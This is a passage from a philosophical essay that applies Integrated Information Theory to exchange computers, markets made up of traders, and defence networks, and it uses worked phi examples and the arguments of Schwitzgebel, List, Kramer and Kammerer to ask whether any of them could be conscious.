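This is awkward, because the best explanation of the suspension refers to the program. Trading stopped because the price fell further than a rule allowed, and a list of everything each transistor did would hide this. A critic can reasonably ask why IIT doesn't describe the machine at the level that best explains its behaviour.

### Would larger units restore the whole?

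Nerve cells, or groups of them, seem to be better units than atoms for calculating a brain's phi, so perhaps the right units for an exchange are also larger than a logic gate. They might be the prices in the order book, or whole servers.

Kanai and Ma, who defend a form of functionalism based on a system's internal organisation, press this objection in two ways. First, they argue that treating a computer's hardware elements as its units brings in an outsider's point of view, which is odd for a theory meant to describe systems from the inside. The machine's real units might be combinations of elements, such as a weighted mixture of several hardware variables. Second, they question the exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one grain. Without it, a simulated brain could have an experience at its own coarse grain whatever was happening among the transistors. They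 claim only that the verdict on simulations depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false.

IIT allows large units, so its supporters can answer that the theory never limited the analysis of computers to their smallest parts. But a large unit must still pass the theory's test of internal integration. Marshall and colleagues explain that without this test, an analyst would be building an irreducible whole out of reducible components. They report that their computer still fails to reproduce the target's structure at coarser grains, for two reasons from their earlier paper *Intrinsic Units* (2024). The groups of elements that qualify as units don't match the functions the computer performs, and the bottlenecks remain however the analyst groups the elements.

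A server might store a share price of £10.03 as 64 bits in a register. The matching engine processes this as a single number, but physically it is 64 cells that each hold a bit and have little or no effect on one another, so under IIT they would count as 64 units rather than one. The whole server would not count as one unit either if, like the 117-unit computer, it has a system phi of zero.

A functionalist could object to the test itself. The 64 cells may not affect one another, but the circuit that compares two prices responds to all of them together and produces one answer. That gives the register a kind of unity in its effects, and it's not obvious why unity has to come from links among the cells. Marshall and colleagues' reason for requiring internal integration will persuade people who already accept IIT's postulates, but it gives a functionalist little reason to agree.

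The second problem is harder to avoid, because bottlenecks make any large complex unlikely. An exchange isn't simulating anything, so it doesn't need to reproduce a target's structure, but it does need to form a large complex of some kind. Even if we treat the gateway, sequencer, matching engine and data feed as four large units, influence runs mostly one way through them, and the backward signals carry very little. Dropping the exclusion postulate wouldn't change this, because it would only let a coarse system be conscious alongside a finer one, and the coarse system would still need a phi above zero. Kanai and Ma's unusual units might do better, but their proposal leaves open which units are the right ones, so it doesn't yet identify any large complex in a computer.

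### Shanahan's digital twin

Shanahan asks what would happen if tiny robots replaced the neurons in Tononi's brain one at a time, without his knowledge. The robots send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its output. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them, until it simulates the whole brain. Shanahan assumes that Tononi's behaviour never changes.

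His consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or last throughout, as functionalists expect. Shanahan thinks Tononi and Koch are committed to gradual fading, because phi would fall as the physical feedback loops disappeared. The result would be a "Twin Tononi" who feels nothing but still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious.

Then someone shows the twin a scan of his head. He could reject the scan, but the evidence is good. He could conclude that he isn't conscious, but Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he is certain of, and the twin reasons just as Tononi does. So the twin would probably give up IIT's claim about digital machines. Tononi would then have to say that the twin was wrong to think he was conscious.

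Shanahan then supposes that the process is reversible, and that someone tortures the twin before restoring Tononi's biological brain. The twin screams and begs, but according to IIT, nobody suffers. Tononi is then offered $10,000 to go through it again, with a promise that the memory will be erased before he returns to his biological brain. If he really believes that the twin feels nothing, he should accept, but Shanahan doubts that even IIT's most committed supporter would.

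He is probably right about that, but the refusal shows only that people aren't certain of IIT. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the theory is correct still sees a one in ten chance of being tortured, and $10,000 is too little for that risk. The refusal would count against IIT only if it came from supporters who had no doubts about the theory.

Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is stronger. Tononi hasn't scanned his own brain and calculated its phi, so his high phi plays no part in his claim to be conscious. The twin makes the same claim by the same steps, so it is hard to see why Tononi should be justified and the twin mistaken.

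IIT can answer much as it answers Herzog and colleagues' charge of self-defeat. According to *Only what exists can cause*, when a person decides to act, the experience of deciding causes the action, and the same should apply to saying "I am conscious". The speaker doesn't need to know anything about phi, just as a thirsty person can want water without knowing any chemistry. The twin's words, by contrast, come from many separate events in transistors, with no experience behind them. This reply is consistent, but it relies on IIT's own account of causation, which Shanahan has no reason to accept. It also leaves Tononi unable to use his certainty as evidence that he isn't the twin, since the twin would say the same thing.

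In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) gives two replies to arguments from neuron replacement. The first is that the replacement process guarantees the same reports whether or not consciousness survives, so we can't use the reports to tell whether it did. This helps IIT because it removes the twin's testimony as evidence. The second, which he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that no silicon part could stand in for a neuron. Neurons respond to the timing of signals, tens of thousands of ion channels, nitric oxide drifting through their membranes and chemicals in the blood, so the only adequate substitute is probably another neuron. This reply is less useful to IIT, which implies that the simulation would lack experience even if it worked perfectly.

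Shanahan also admits that functionalism has the same problem with self-knowledge, because people have no more access to their brain's functional organisation than to its phi. He thinks neither theory should settle the question in advance, and that we should wait until we meet human-level AI and decide by interacting with it.

This advice doesn't help much with an exchange. Anyone can interact with a matching engine by sending it orders, but it returns only trades and prices. The thought experiment is persuasive because the twin was once a person, still talks like one and screams when hurt. None of that applies to a matching engine, so someone could accept everything Shanahan says about simulated brains and still think that the exchange's computers feel nothing. Functionalists would have to ask whether matching orders involves the right functions for consciousness, and many would say no. IIT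 also implies that the computers aren't conscious, regardless of what functions they perform.

### How a strict theory can look liberal

Schwitzgebel describes IIT as potentially even more liberal about machine consciousness than its main rivals. He reads it as implying that some current AI systems are slightly conscious, and that engineers could easily design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. Yet Tononi, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block co-wrote a 2026 *Nature* article called "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be", which *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites.

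The two descriptions are compatible if we specify which system is supposed to be conscious. IIT requires little for a system to have some experience, but it has strict criteria for where one experiencing system ends and another begins. Schwitzgebel explains that engineers build standard computers out of separate modules that work internally and pass on finished results, so most of the integration is inside the modules. He concludes that IIT implies a limited consciousness in many small subsystems and nothing humanlike in the machine as a whole.

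The 117-unit computer has about one complex for every five units. If a processor with ten billion logic elements divided into complexes at the same rate, it would contain about two billion. This extrapolation is very rough, but it gives an idea of how much consciousness, in a sense, IIT might find in an exchange's data centre. None of it would belong to the exchange. A register that holds part of a share price has no access to what the price means, and it would have the same kind of structure if it held part of a salary. Adding the complexes together wouldn't produce a larger mind either, just as the experiences of people in a stadium don't combine into a single experience.

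Schwitzgebel's point about easy design also applies to a stock exchange. An engineer could install a large grid of logic gates in the data centre without connecting it to anything else. If IIT is right about such grids, the grid would be conscious, but the trading system would remain unconscious.

### From 117 units to a data centre

Nobody has calculated phi for a real server, so the verdict on an exchange depends on the claim that size makes no difference. Marshall and colleagues argue that the features that break up their computer would persist even if it were extended indefinitely to simulate more complicated targets. That seems right for larger copies of the same design, but an exchange's processors differ in design as well as size. They have several cores that keep their stored data consistent with one another, and many slow their own clocks when they get hot, which gives the rest of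 the chip some influence over the clock. With these extra loops, the simple argument from the clock no longer guarantees a score of exactly zero. The verdict then depends on the bottlenecks, and how large a complex could form between them is an open question.

This is easier to investigate in a computer than in a brain. An engineer can work out a chip's transition probabilities from its design, without observing what it does from every possible state. Marshall and colleagues point out that bottlenecks allow shortcuts in the calculation that wouldn't work in a densely connected system. An exact analysis of one small block of a real processor would be a much better test than another argument about toy computers.

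The comparison with payroll software also assumes a general-purpose processor. Some trading systems use field-programmable gate arrays, chips on which the program sets the connections between logic elements. Reprogramming the chip changes which elements can influence which others, so the conclusion about whether it is conscious could depend on the program.

The results also depend on the formula. Findlay and colleagues completed their analysis before the 2025 revision of system phi. If the target's four units are perfectly deterministic, the revised formula gives the target a score of zero too, which removes the contrast with the computer. Marshall and colleagues propose adding noise to both the target and the simulating machine in their next study. The revision mostly strengthens the case that an exchange is not conscious. A memory cell that fails once in a thousand trillion steps can't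 have a system phi above about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ ibits, so even the tiny complexes in the hardware would score almost zero.

Different hardware could still reverse IIT's conclusion. Campero and colleagues distinguish objections that rule out digital consciousness altogether from those that say only that running the right program isn't enough. IIT's objection to conventional computers is of the weaker kind, because it concerns their physical wiring. If an exchange moved its matching engine to chips with dense, brain-like connections, it could make the same trades at the same prices, but IIT might then count part of the new hardware as a large complex.

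## Would the market as a whole, traders included, be conscious?

Adding the traders closes the feedback loop that an exchange's computers leave open, so the whole market could have a system phi above zero even though its computers alone break up into fragments. Under IIT, the market would almost certainly still be unconscious, because each trader's brain probably has a higher phi and the exclusion postulate allows only one of two overlapping systems to be conscious. Without that postulate, the market might have some faint experience of its own.

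### Schwitzgebel's conscious United States

The best-known argument for group consciousness doesn't depend on IIT. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses it to materialists, who think that people are conscious because of the way their matter is organised. By "the United States" he means a concrete object, spread across a continent, with people among its parts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

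1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require language or great intelligence.
2. Aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some possible aliens of this kind have bodies scattered through space or made of smaller animals, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
4. The United States has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious, and has them to at least the same degree as a rabbit.

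Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two imaginary species. Supersquids have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. They can detach the tentacles and send them to hunt while still thinking as one animal. Antheads look like woolly mammoths and appreciate Shakespeare, but they have ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect knows who Shakespeare was. Both species talk about their experiences as we do, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would be Earthly chauvinism to deny that they have any.

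For the fourth step, Schwitzgebel estimates how much information Americans exchange. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 300 million people, and an eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one in 300 of those cells' signals counts as information from other people, the total is also about 10¹⁴. Schwitzgebel accepts that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. He adds that the United States uses its information to pursue goals and monitor itself. For example, its army goes around a mountain in its path, its census counts its people, and its diplomats announce its positions.

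Eric Schwitzgebel emailed several prominent materialists about the idea, and about half of those who replied did not rule it out (*An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, 2014).

### What a market shares with a country

A large market can easily match the figure of 10¹⁴. Three million people would be enough if a third of what they saw came from market screens. But reaching it proves little, because those people are all looking at much the same prices, and a million copies of a price contain no more information than one.

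Markets also respond to events in ways that nobody plans. In an earlier draft with the same title, Schwitzgebel (2012) suggests that the United States might react intelligently to a change in foreign company law by shifting its imports and exports, without any American recognising the pattern. A market's goal is harder to identify than an army's, because an army has a destination, while buyers in a market want low prices and sellers want high ones.

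For this reason a market probably isn't a group agent, meaning an organised collective that can be said to hold beliefs and aims. Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, counts companies, courts and states as group agents, but not the people who happen to be shopping in a supermarket. A market has more structure than a crowd of shoppers, but it has no aims of its own. The company that runs the exchange does, but it is a different and much smaller group. Lacking aims doesn't rule out consciousness under IIT, which doesn't require a conscious system to have them.

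A market also makes no self-reports. A government can state its country's view, but a spokesperson for an exchange speaks only for the company, and a journalist who calls the market nervous describes it from outside. This doesn't settle whether the market is conscious. Schwitzgebel points out in a 2012 draft that if consciousness required the ability to report being conscious, even four-year-olds might not qualify.

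The lack of reports removes one of the two main reasons for accepting the creatures in Schwitzgebel's argument. We accept that rabbits are conscious largely because their brains resemble ours, and we would accept that supersquids are conscious because they would talk and act as we do. A market doesn't resemble our brains, and it doesn't talk or act as we do. Schwitzgebel also imagines "squidbits", scattered animals that are only as clever as rabbits and don't talk, but they at least flee from predators. A materialist could therefore accept his first three steps and consistently deny that a market meets the fourth.

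The philosopher Fred Dretske raised a different objection in correspondence with Schwitzgebel, arguing that the United States can't be conscious because its representations depend on the minds of others, much as a column of mercury shows the temperature only because people read it that way. The objection might seem to apply to prices too, since they mean something only to traders. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the United States, not outside users. The same reply works for a market that includes its traders, but not for the exchange's computers alone.

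### Four traders who copy one another

A market's phi depends on how its traders influence one another. Suppose four traders, Ann, Ben, Carl and Dana, each buy or sell at each step. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the group's state contains 4 bits of information. In the simple whole-minus-sum formula, the group is divided into two parts, and phi is the information the whole group's present choices give about its previous choices, minus the information each part's present choices give about that part's own previous choices.

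Suppose first that Ann and Ben copy each other, and so do Carl and Dana, so the four traders form two separate markets. The group's present choices reveal all 4 bits of its past, but each pair's present choices also reveal both bits of that pair's past. Phi is therefore 4 − (2 + 2) = 0.

Now suppose the four form a ring. Ann copies Ben, Ben copies Carl, Carl copies Dana and Dana copies Ann. The whole still reveals 4 bits, but every division now loses some of that information.

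| Division of the ring | Parts added together (bits) | Phi (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben / Carl and Dana | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Ben and Carl / Dana and Ann | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Ann and Carl / Ben and Dana | 0 + 0 | 4 |
| Any one trader / the other three | 0 + 2 | 2 |

In the first row, Ann's choice reveals what Ben did before, which counts because they are in the same part. Ben's choice reveals what Carl did, which doesn't count because Carl is in the other part. The division that loses the least information gives 4 − 2 = 2 bits, so the ring's phi is 2 bits. Adding traders wouldn't raise it, because a ring of a million people can still be divided by cutting two links, which also gives a phi of 2 bits.

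Real traders seldom copy a neighbour and instead look at a published price. Suppose that all four follow the price's last move, and that the price then moves whichever way they traded. Phi is 0 for this market, although it may look more integrated than the ring because everyone influences everyone else. After one step the four traders always agree, so the only things left to know are what the price did and what the traders did. If the four possible combinations are equally likely, that makes 2 bits. If we separate Ann from the rest, we can still learn both bits from the price and the other three traders, and we learn nothing about Ann's past from Ann alone. Ann is therefore redundant, and phi is 2 − 2 = 0.

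A market in which everyone reacts to the same number in the same way has no integration by this formula, however many people take part. Phi can rise only if traders respond differently, for example if some buy after a fall and others sell.

### Three reasons to expect a low phi

List argues that phi is low, though not zero, in real organisations such as companies and states. He expects it to be far below the phi of a rat's or mouse's brain. Max Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, replies to each of List's three reasons.

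List's first reason is that large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units, which depend on one another less than the members within each unit do. Kramer answers that this varies with the activity, since a player can dribble a ball alone but needs a teammate to pass it. Even departments that normally ignore one another may pool what they know when the company acts as a whole, much as separate brain areas contribute to the experience of a single object.

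This reply depends on counting only the information relevant to the group's task, but phi is not restricted to that information. If a company can be divided with little loss of integrated information, its phi is low, however well its departments cooperate on a particular decision. List's point also applies to a stock market, where the people who trade one company's shares may have little to do with those who trade another's. A small group of traders who watch one another closely might have a higher phi than the whole market.

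List considers a company's board of directors, which might play the part of the company's cortex. He thinks the board would still work fairly well if a random process replaced some of its members, so the others can't depend on them very much. Kramer doubts this and gives a counterexample from doubles tennis. If a random process replaced one player, the other would have to cover the whole court.

Both examples are sound, but the board is closer to most organisations, and a simple calculation supports List. Suppose that nine directors decide by majority and influence one another only through the result. If the vote is 5 to 4, we can replace the vote of any one director on the losing side with a coin toss without changing the result. If the vote is 9 to 0, we can do this to any one of the nine. Every possible vote includes at least one such director, and cutting that director's outgoing connection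 makes no difference, so system phi is zero in IIT 4.0. This result would not apply if the directors argued with one another before voting. It also does not apply to a market, because an order book records every order and not just the majority's choice.

List's third reason is that most of the information processing in a group happens inside its members. He takes the idea from the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested it to Schwitzgebel without endorsing it. If an anthead had two people in its hump instead of ten million insects, and they talked constantly and steered the animal together, there would seem to be two minds and not a third.

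Schwitzgebel replies that most of the processing in a brain also happens within its parts. For example, a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then alert the rest of the animal. He adds that two people talking exchange very little information compared with 300 million people. Kramer points to long-term couples who rely on each other to remember different things, and to brainstorming sessions where the best ideas combine different people's suggestions.

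In IIT, though, the amount of thinking inside each trader doesn't directly affect the market's phi. The ring of four scores 2 bits whether its members are brilliant people or simple switches. List's third reason does support the claim that each *member* has a high phi, which matters because of exclusion.

List and Kramer disagree less than they appear to. List allows that a science-fiction group could have a high phi, and Kramer claims mainly that groups can be conscious in principle. List is probably right about existing markets. Kramer's most convincing examples are a couple and a tennis pair, and a pair can be divided by cutting the single, fairly narrow channel between its members.

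### If the market overtook its traders

Even a market with a high phi would not be conscious under IIT if one of its traders had a brain with a higher phi. An analyst would have to set that brain aside as a complex and test the market again without it. The remaining market could be conscious only if its phi were higher than that of every trader's brain still in it.

If engineers kept adding links between traders until this happened, the market would be the complex and the traders would all stop being conscious. Their brains could be working just as before, and they would go on trading, chatting and insisting that they were awake.

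Schwitzgebel makes the same point with an election. With enough voters and enough questions on the ballot, the electorate might integrate more information than a human brain. It would overtake the brain at an exact threshold, so a single extra ballot could make every voter unconscious.

An ordinary election is a poor example for IIT. Votes affect the count, but the count doesn't affect voters until the polls close, so influence runs one way and system phi is zero. An online democracy where citizens voted all day on a stream of proposals and could see the running totals would be a better example, because each vote could affect later votes. Markets already have this kind of feedback.

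It's hard to say how far a real market is from having a higher system phi than a trader's brain. A person who chooses once a second among 1,000 possible orders sends the market about 10 bits a second, a tiny amount compared with the traffic inside that person's brain. But the 2025 formula for system phi compresses large differences. A system that loses only 10 bits across its weakest cut can still score up to about 2.2 ibits, while one that loses a million bits can score at most about 16. It's reasonable to guess that every trader's brain scores higher than the market, but no one has shown it.

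A supporter of IIT could accept the sharp threshold, since nature has others, such as the temperature at which water freezes. But freezing changes how water behaves, whereas the extra ballot need not change anything a voter does, says or remembers. The objection is therefore similar to the unfolding argument, in which a system's consciousness could disappear while its reports stayed the same.

Ned Block's thought experiment, in which tiny conscious organisms enter someone's brain and take over the work of neurons, is less of a problem for IIT than critics suggest. Block aimed it at Hilary Putnam, who had stipulated that nothing able to feel pain can have parts that also feel pain, mainly to avoid saying that a swarm of bees might feel pain as one animal. Under Putnam's rule, a single such organism would make its host unable to feel pain.

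IIT gives a milder result. If the creature has a lower phi than its host, it loses consciousness and the host is unaffected. If it has a higher phi, the analyst sets it aside and tests the rest of the brain, which is missing only one neuron and should still be a complex. The host would risk losing consciousness only if high-phi creatures replaced a large share of its neurons, which is roughly the situation of a market made of people.

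### Why IIT allows only one

Tononi and Koch base exclusion on the axiom that every experience is definite. They infer that only one of several overlapping systems can be the physical basis of an experience.

Kramer accepts the premise but not the inference. Two people watching the same scene each have a definite experience of it, and if a group also had an experience, it could be just as definite as those of its members. This seems right, because the axiom requires each experience to have a border but doesn't specify how many experiences there are.

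Tononi also appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to. He finds it absurd that two people in conversation could produce a third consciousness. Schwitzgebel finds it strange that Tononi trusts intuition here while attributing a little consciousness to a single light sensor. The razor is also difficult to apply to wholes and parts. For example, nobody rejects the existence of a hydrogen atom as an unnecessary addition to its proton and electron.

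A related argument is that if the cells in Ann's brain fully explain why she placed an order, also crediting the market with causing it seems to count the same cause twice. Kramer compares this to an older philosophical argument that minds cause nothing because brain cells do all the causing. He points out that we still say a baseball broke a window, although its particles were enough to do so. Unlike the older argument, IIT selects the level with the highest phi, not the smallest parts.

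A better case for exclusion starts with a single brain. If Ann's brain is conscious, then her brain minus any one neuron would presumably be conscious too, since one neuron makes almost no difference. With 86 billion neurons, that gives 86 billion slightly different conscious systems in Ann's head, and more if we remove two neurons at a time. Some rule has to exclude all but one of these systems. But a rule that excludes near-copies of the same brain doesn't have to exclude the market, which isn't a near-copy of anyone's brain.

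### Kammerer's narrower rule

François Kammerer proposes a rule that forbids only some conscious wholes with conscious parts. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, doesn't use phi. He assumes that a system with the right functional organisation is normally conscious, and then adds an exception. A whole lacks a particular conscious state if two conditions both hold:

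- One of its parts can do its job only by having conscious thoughts about the whole.
- Without parts that had such thoughts, the whole would no longer have the organisation that normally produces that state.

Kammerer argues that the United States meets both conditions because it depends on citizens who think about what the country is and what it should do. Antheads don't meet them, because their insects know nothing about the mammoth. Block's traveller doesn't either, because an ordinary neuron could do the tiny creature's job. The rule also fits our reaction to a car and its driver, which move purposefully through traffic only because the driver is thinking about where the car should go.

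Kammerer's rule excludes consciousness in the United States, but it might not exclude it in a market. Some traders think about the market as a whole, but many only ask whether one share is cheap, and trading programs, as far as we know, don't think consciously about anything. If programs could replace the people without changing the market's organisation, Kammerer's second condition would not hold. He accepts that people could be part of a conscious group without knowing it. His rule therefore doesn't show that a market is unconscious, although a market would still need the right organisation to be conscious.

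Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence he has seen of a rule against conscious parts, but raises three problems. One is that it still allows other groups to be conscious, which was his main point. It may even allow the United States to be conscious, because when Americans think about their country, they may have in mind its government or its land rather than the scattered object made of people and computers that he is talking about.

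The word "requires" raises another problem. Schwitzgebel imagines a man called Leo, who manages the video feeds that let a conscious group see the Tonga Trench.

- **Monday:** Leo does his job without knowing that the group exists.
- **Tuesday:** He learns about it and carries on as before.
- **Wednesday:** He is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to go blind.
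- **Thursday:** He feels better and no longer needs that reason.

On Wednesday, Leo's work depends on his conscious thought about the group, so by Kammerer's rule the group's visual experience of the trench would disappear, then return on Thursday. The video feeds would be the same on all four days, and nobody else would know about Leo's mood. Kammerer could say that Leo's thought isn't strictly required, since someone else could do the job without it. But if the requirement is that strict, hardly anything will meet his first condition, and the rule might not exclude the United States from being conscious either.

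Schwitzgebel's remaining complaint is that the rule looks designed to produce the answer Kammerer wants. Kammerer defends it as a preference for simple explanations, arguing that we shouldn't credit a group with a mind if its members' minds already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel replies that, by the same reasoning, we shouldn't credit people with minds if their cells already explain what they do. Group explanations can also be simpler. An army landed on a particular beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital, and a full account of every soldier's motives would be far longer. Similarly, explaining a market's fall by a rise in interest rates is simpler than describing every trader's motives.

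The Leo case is the most damaging of the three. It shows that Kammerer's rule, like exclusion, can switch a group's experience on and off without any change in what the group does, which is the fault he hoped to avoid.

### If both could be conscious

If IIT gave up exclusion and kept everything else, any market with a system phi above zero would be conscious to some degree, and its traders would stay conscious however high the market's phi was. But twenty traders can form more than a million groups of two or more, and every group whose members all influence one another, directly or through others in the group, could also have an experience of its own. Few people who want the theory to count a market as conscious would want it to count all these groups too.

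The earliest version of IIT had a less drastic rule, which disqualified a system only if it was part of a larger system with a higher phi. Under that rule, Ann's brain minus one neuron is not conscious, because her whole brain has a higher phi. The market can be conscious alongside her, because it isn't part of anything with a higher phi. The rule excludes many of the near-copies, but it doesn't exclude systems slightly larger than Ann's brain. A theorist can therefore rule out at least some near-copies without ruling out conscious groups.

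Anyone who accepts that groups can be conscious also has to explain how the members' experiences relate to the group's. Sam Coleman, a philosopher whom Kramer discusses, argues that points of view can't combine. Suppose one person sees only red and another only blue. A mind that saw both colours would have a third point of view that contained neither of the original ones, because seeing *only* red is part of the first person's experience. Kramer replies that the group's experience may alter what it takes from its members without altering the members' own experiences. He also thinks the group's experience would be selective. If one soldier in a platoon hears a loud bang and another hears nothing, the platoon hears the bang, because it needs to know where loud noises come from.

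IIT suggests a simpler answer. The market's experience would be its own cause–effect structure, and each trader would contribute to it only as a unit that can buy, sell or wait. The traders' own experiences would not be part of it. Ann might sell because she is frightened or because she needs a deposit for a house. If either motive would lead her to act the same way in every situation the market could put her in, the difference between them would not affect the market's experience.

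Kramer expects group consciousness to come and go with the group's work, so that a company would be "asleep" outside office hours. IIT's implications for a market are partly similar. A lull in trading wouldn't end the market's experience, but once the exchange closed for the night, traders could no longer respond to one another through it, and any experience that depended on those links would stop until morning.

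## Would a defence computing network be different?

Under IIT, a system's purpose has no bearing on whether it is conscious, so a defence network is not a better candidate than a market just because it has the clearer purpose of finding threats and directing weapons at them. Today's defence networks are poor candidates under IIT. They run mostly on conventional computers, which break up into tiny complexes under the theory, and armed forces limit the links between their networks to protect secrets. Neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips modelled on the brain, is the most likely to change this assessment. An American nuclear weapons laboratory has two of the largest neuromorphic machines in the world, but both are digital, and their physical wiring may not be brainlike enough.

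### From radar to launcher

An early example is SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence network that the US Air Force began operating in 1958. Radar stations sent aircraft positions over telephone lines to more than 20 direction centres. A computer at each centre joined the readings into tracks, and operators selected aircraft on a screen with light guns. If they decided to intercept one, the computer worked out a course and sent it by radio to a fighter or missile. Neighbouring centres passed tracks to each other.

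The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System does a similar job today. In older Patriot missile units, a launcher depended on its own unit's radar. The new system connects different kinds of radar and launcher to a shared network. Computers in command posts combine several radars' measurements of the same missile into a single track (data fusion). An officer can then use whichever launcher is best placed.

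Information flows from the radars to the launchers, but command posts also send instructions back to the radars, which creates a loop. A second loop passes through the physical world, because the radars stop detecting a missile once an interceptor destroys it. This loop adds nothing to the computers' system phi, since IIT treats everything outside the candidate system as background. To count it, an analyst would have to include the missile in the system.

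| Feature of the network | Likely effect on the whole network's phi | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command posts can redirect the radars | Raises it | Influence runs both ways |
| Posts do different jobs and each responds to many others | Raises it | Any cut changes what many posts do next |
| All tracks pass through one fusion computer | Lowers it | The network has a bottleneck |
| Several posts hold identical copies of the same picture | Lowers it | Losing one copy changes little |
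| Each post can fight on alone | Lowers it | The links make less difference |

The second row follows a rule of thumb from a talk by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* (2018). He said that phi is typically large when each unit has many inputs and outputs and the units do different things, and very low when connections are sparse and the units are all alike. This is only a rough guide, since Tononi's grid of XOR gates is sparse and uniform but can still have a large phi if it is big enough.

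The result also depends on where an analyst draws the network's border. In one five-unit example in *System Integrated Information*, each unit added to the candidate system raises its intrinsic information, but only the full set of five has no "fault line", a place where the system divides easily. An analyst who left out a relay station might therefore conclude that a network splits into two halves, even though the relay joins them.

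### Isolated networks and data diodes

American defence agencies keep information at different levels of secrecy on different networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified but sensitive traffic, SIPRNet carries secret information, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. If two networks have no link, an analyst can cut between them without losing anything, so the two together have a system phi of zero, however sophisticated each network is.

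Complete isolation is inconvenient because people working on a secret network still need weather forecasts and other unclassified data. One solution is a data diode, a device that passes data in one direction only. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. Secrets can't leak back through it, but the receiver also can't request a damaged message again, so the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

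In IIT, two networks joined only by a diode have a combined system phi of zero, just as they would with no cable between them, because the link runs only one way. *PyPhi* (2017), which describes a software package for calculating phi, includes a proof for an earlier version of the measure that phi is zero in any network where some units can't influence others, even indirectly. Albantakis and colleagues define system phi in IIT 4.0 so that it has the same property.

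Under the simple whole-minus-sum formula, replacing a two-way link with a diode halves the integration, whereas in IIT 4.0 it removes all of it. If a coin toss sets unit A on the unclassified side, and unit B on the secret side copies A through the diode, the two match the one-way pair in the earlier two-unit examples, and phi is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If A also copied B, phi would be 2 bits. An engineer who measured traffic with the simple formula could easily mistake a well-isolated secret network for part of a larger integrated system.

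Although the combined network has a phi of zero, the system on either side of the diode could still contain a complex. Installing the diode could help the secret network count as conscious, because it removes a larger system that might otherwise have had a higher phi.

Networks that look separate on an organisation chart can also still affect each other. Two encrypted networks that share a cable can slow each other down, which is a causal influence even though no message passes between them. People also link networks. An officer may read a warning on a secret terminal and then order more fuel on an unclassified one. If we count officers as parts of the system, their actions can provide the return path that the diode blocks.

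But such a loop adds very little. Suppose the only return path is one on/off signal, read by a single unit. Cutting the path means replacing the signal with a coin toss, which matches the true signal half the time. The cut can therefore at most halve the probability of the network's next state, a loss of no more than log₂ 2 = 1 ibit, however many units each side has. The ring of six noisy units scored 1.74 ibits under the same 2023 formula. IIT's correction for the number of connections also makes an even split through a narrow link especially likely to be the weakest cut. An officer could send more than one signal, but then the exclusion postulate becomes a problem, because the officer's brain probably has a higher phi than the network.

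### Why neuromorphic hardware might count

A conventional computer stores data in one place, processes it in another, and moves it between the two through narrow channels. Neuromorphic designs put memory next to many small processing circuits that work in parallel and exchange brief signals, loosely like the spikes of nerve cells. Marshall and colleagues say that these designs are better suited to high phi because they lack the bottlenecks that divide conventional computers into small complexes.

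Tononi and Koch think the important difference is that the brainlike connections physically exist. They compare a simulated brain to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space–time around the computer running it. As Cerullo summarises their view, an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, but a conventional computer simulating the same brain would not. In his 2018 talk, Koch went further and said that building human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic architectures.

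The comparison with a star assumes that consciousness is like gravity, which a simulated star doesn't have. A functionalist would say it is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. Since this is the point in dispute, the comparison explains why neuromorphic machines are better candidates for consciousness under IIT, but it gives a functionalist little reason to agree.

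Cerullo adds an objection based on "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red). As in Shanahan's thought experiment, tiny machines and an outside computer take over from a person's nerve cells, but here they can also hand back control. According to IIT, the person's experience should change or disappear each time control switches. The same could happen in a defence network with a neuromorphic processor and a conventional backup. If the backup took over during a fault, the network might stop having experiences while tracking a missile, with no change in its output. This objection is unlikely to persuade supporters of IIT, who already accept that experience can vary while behaviour stays the same.

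Nobody has yet shown by calculation that a neuromorphic machine forms a large complex. Marshall and colleagues propose to start with a small model that reproduces the behaviour of a simple target system, as their 117-unit computer did. They point out that the shortcuts that made the earlier analysis manageable relied on bottlenecks, which the neuromorphic machine lacks. They say the machine might have hardly any cause–effect structure, a rich one that resembles the target's, or a rich one unrelated to what it is simulating. In the last case, a machine that tracks missiles could be conscious but have no experience of missiles.

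### The machines at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work for America's nuclear weapons, has two large neuromorphic systems. The bigger one, Hala Point, arrived in early 2024 and is about the size of a microwave oven. Intel built it and announced it as the world's largest neuromorphic system. The other, NERL Braunfels, arrived in 2025 through a partnership with the German company SpiNNcloud.

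| | Hala Point | NERL Braunfels |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Intel Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 |
| Number of chips | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Processing cores | over 140,000 | about 176,000 |
| Artificial neurons | 1.15 billion | 175 million |
| Neurons per core | about 8,000 | about 1,000 |

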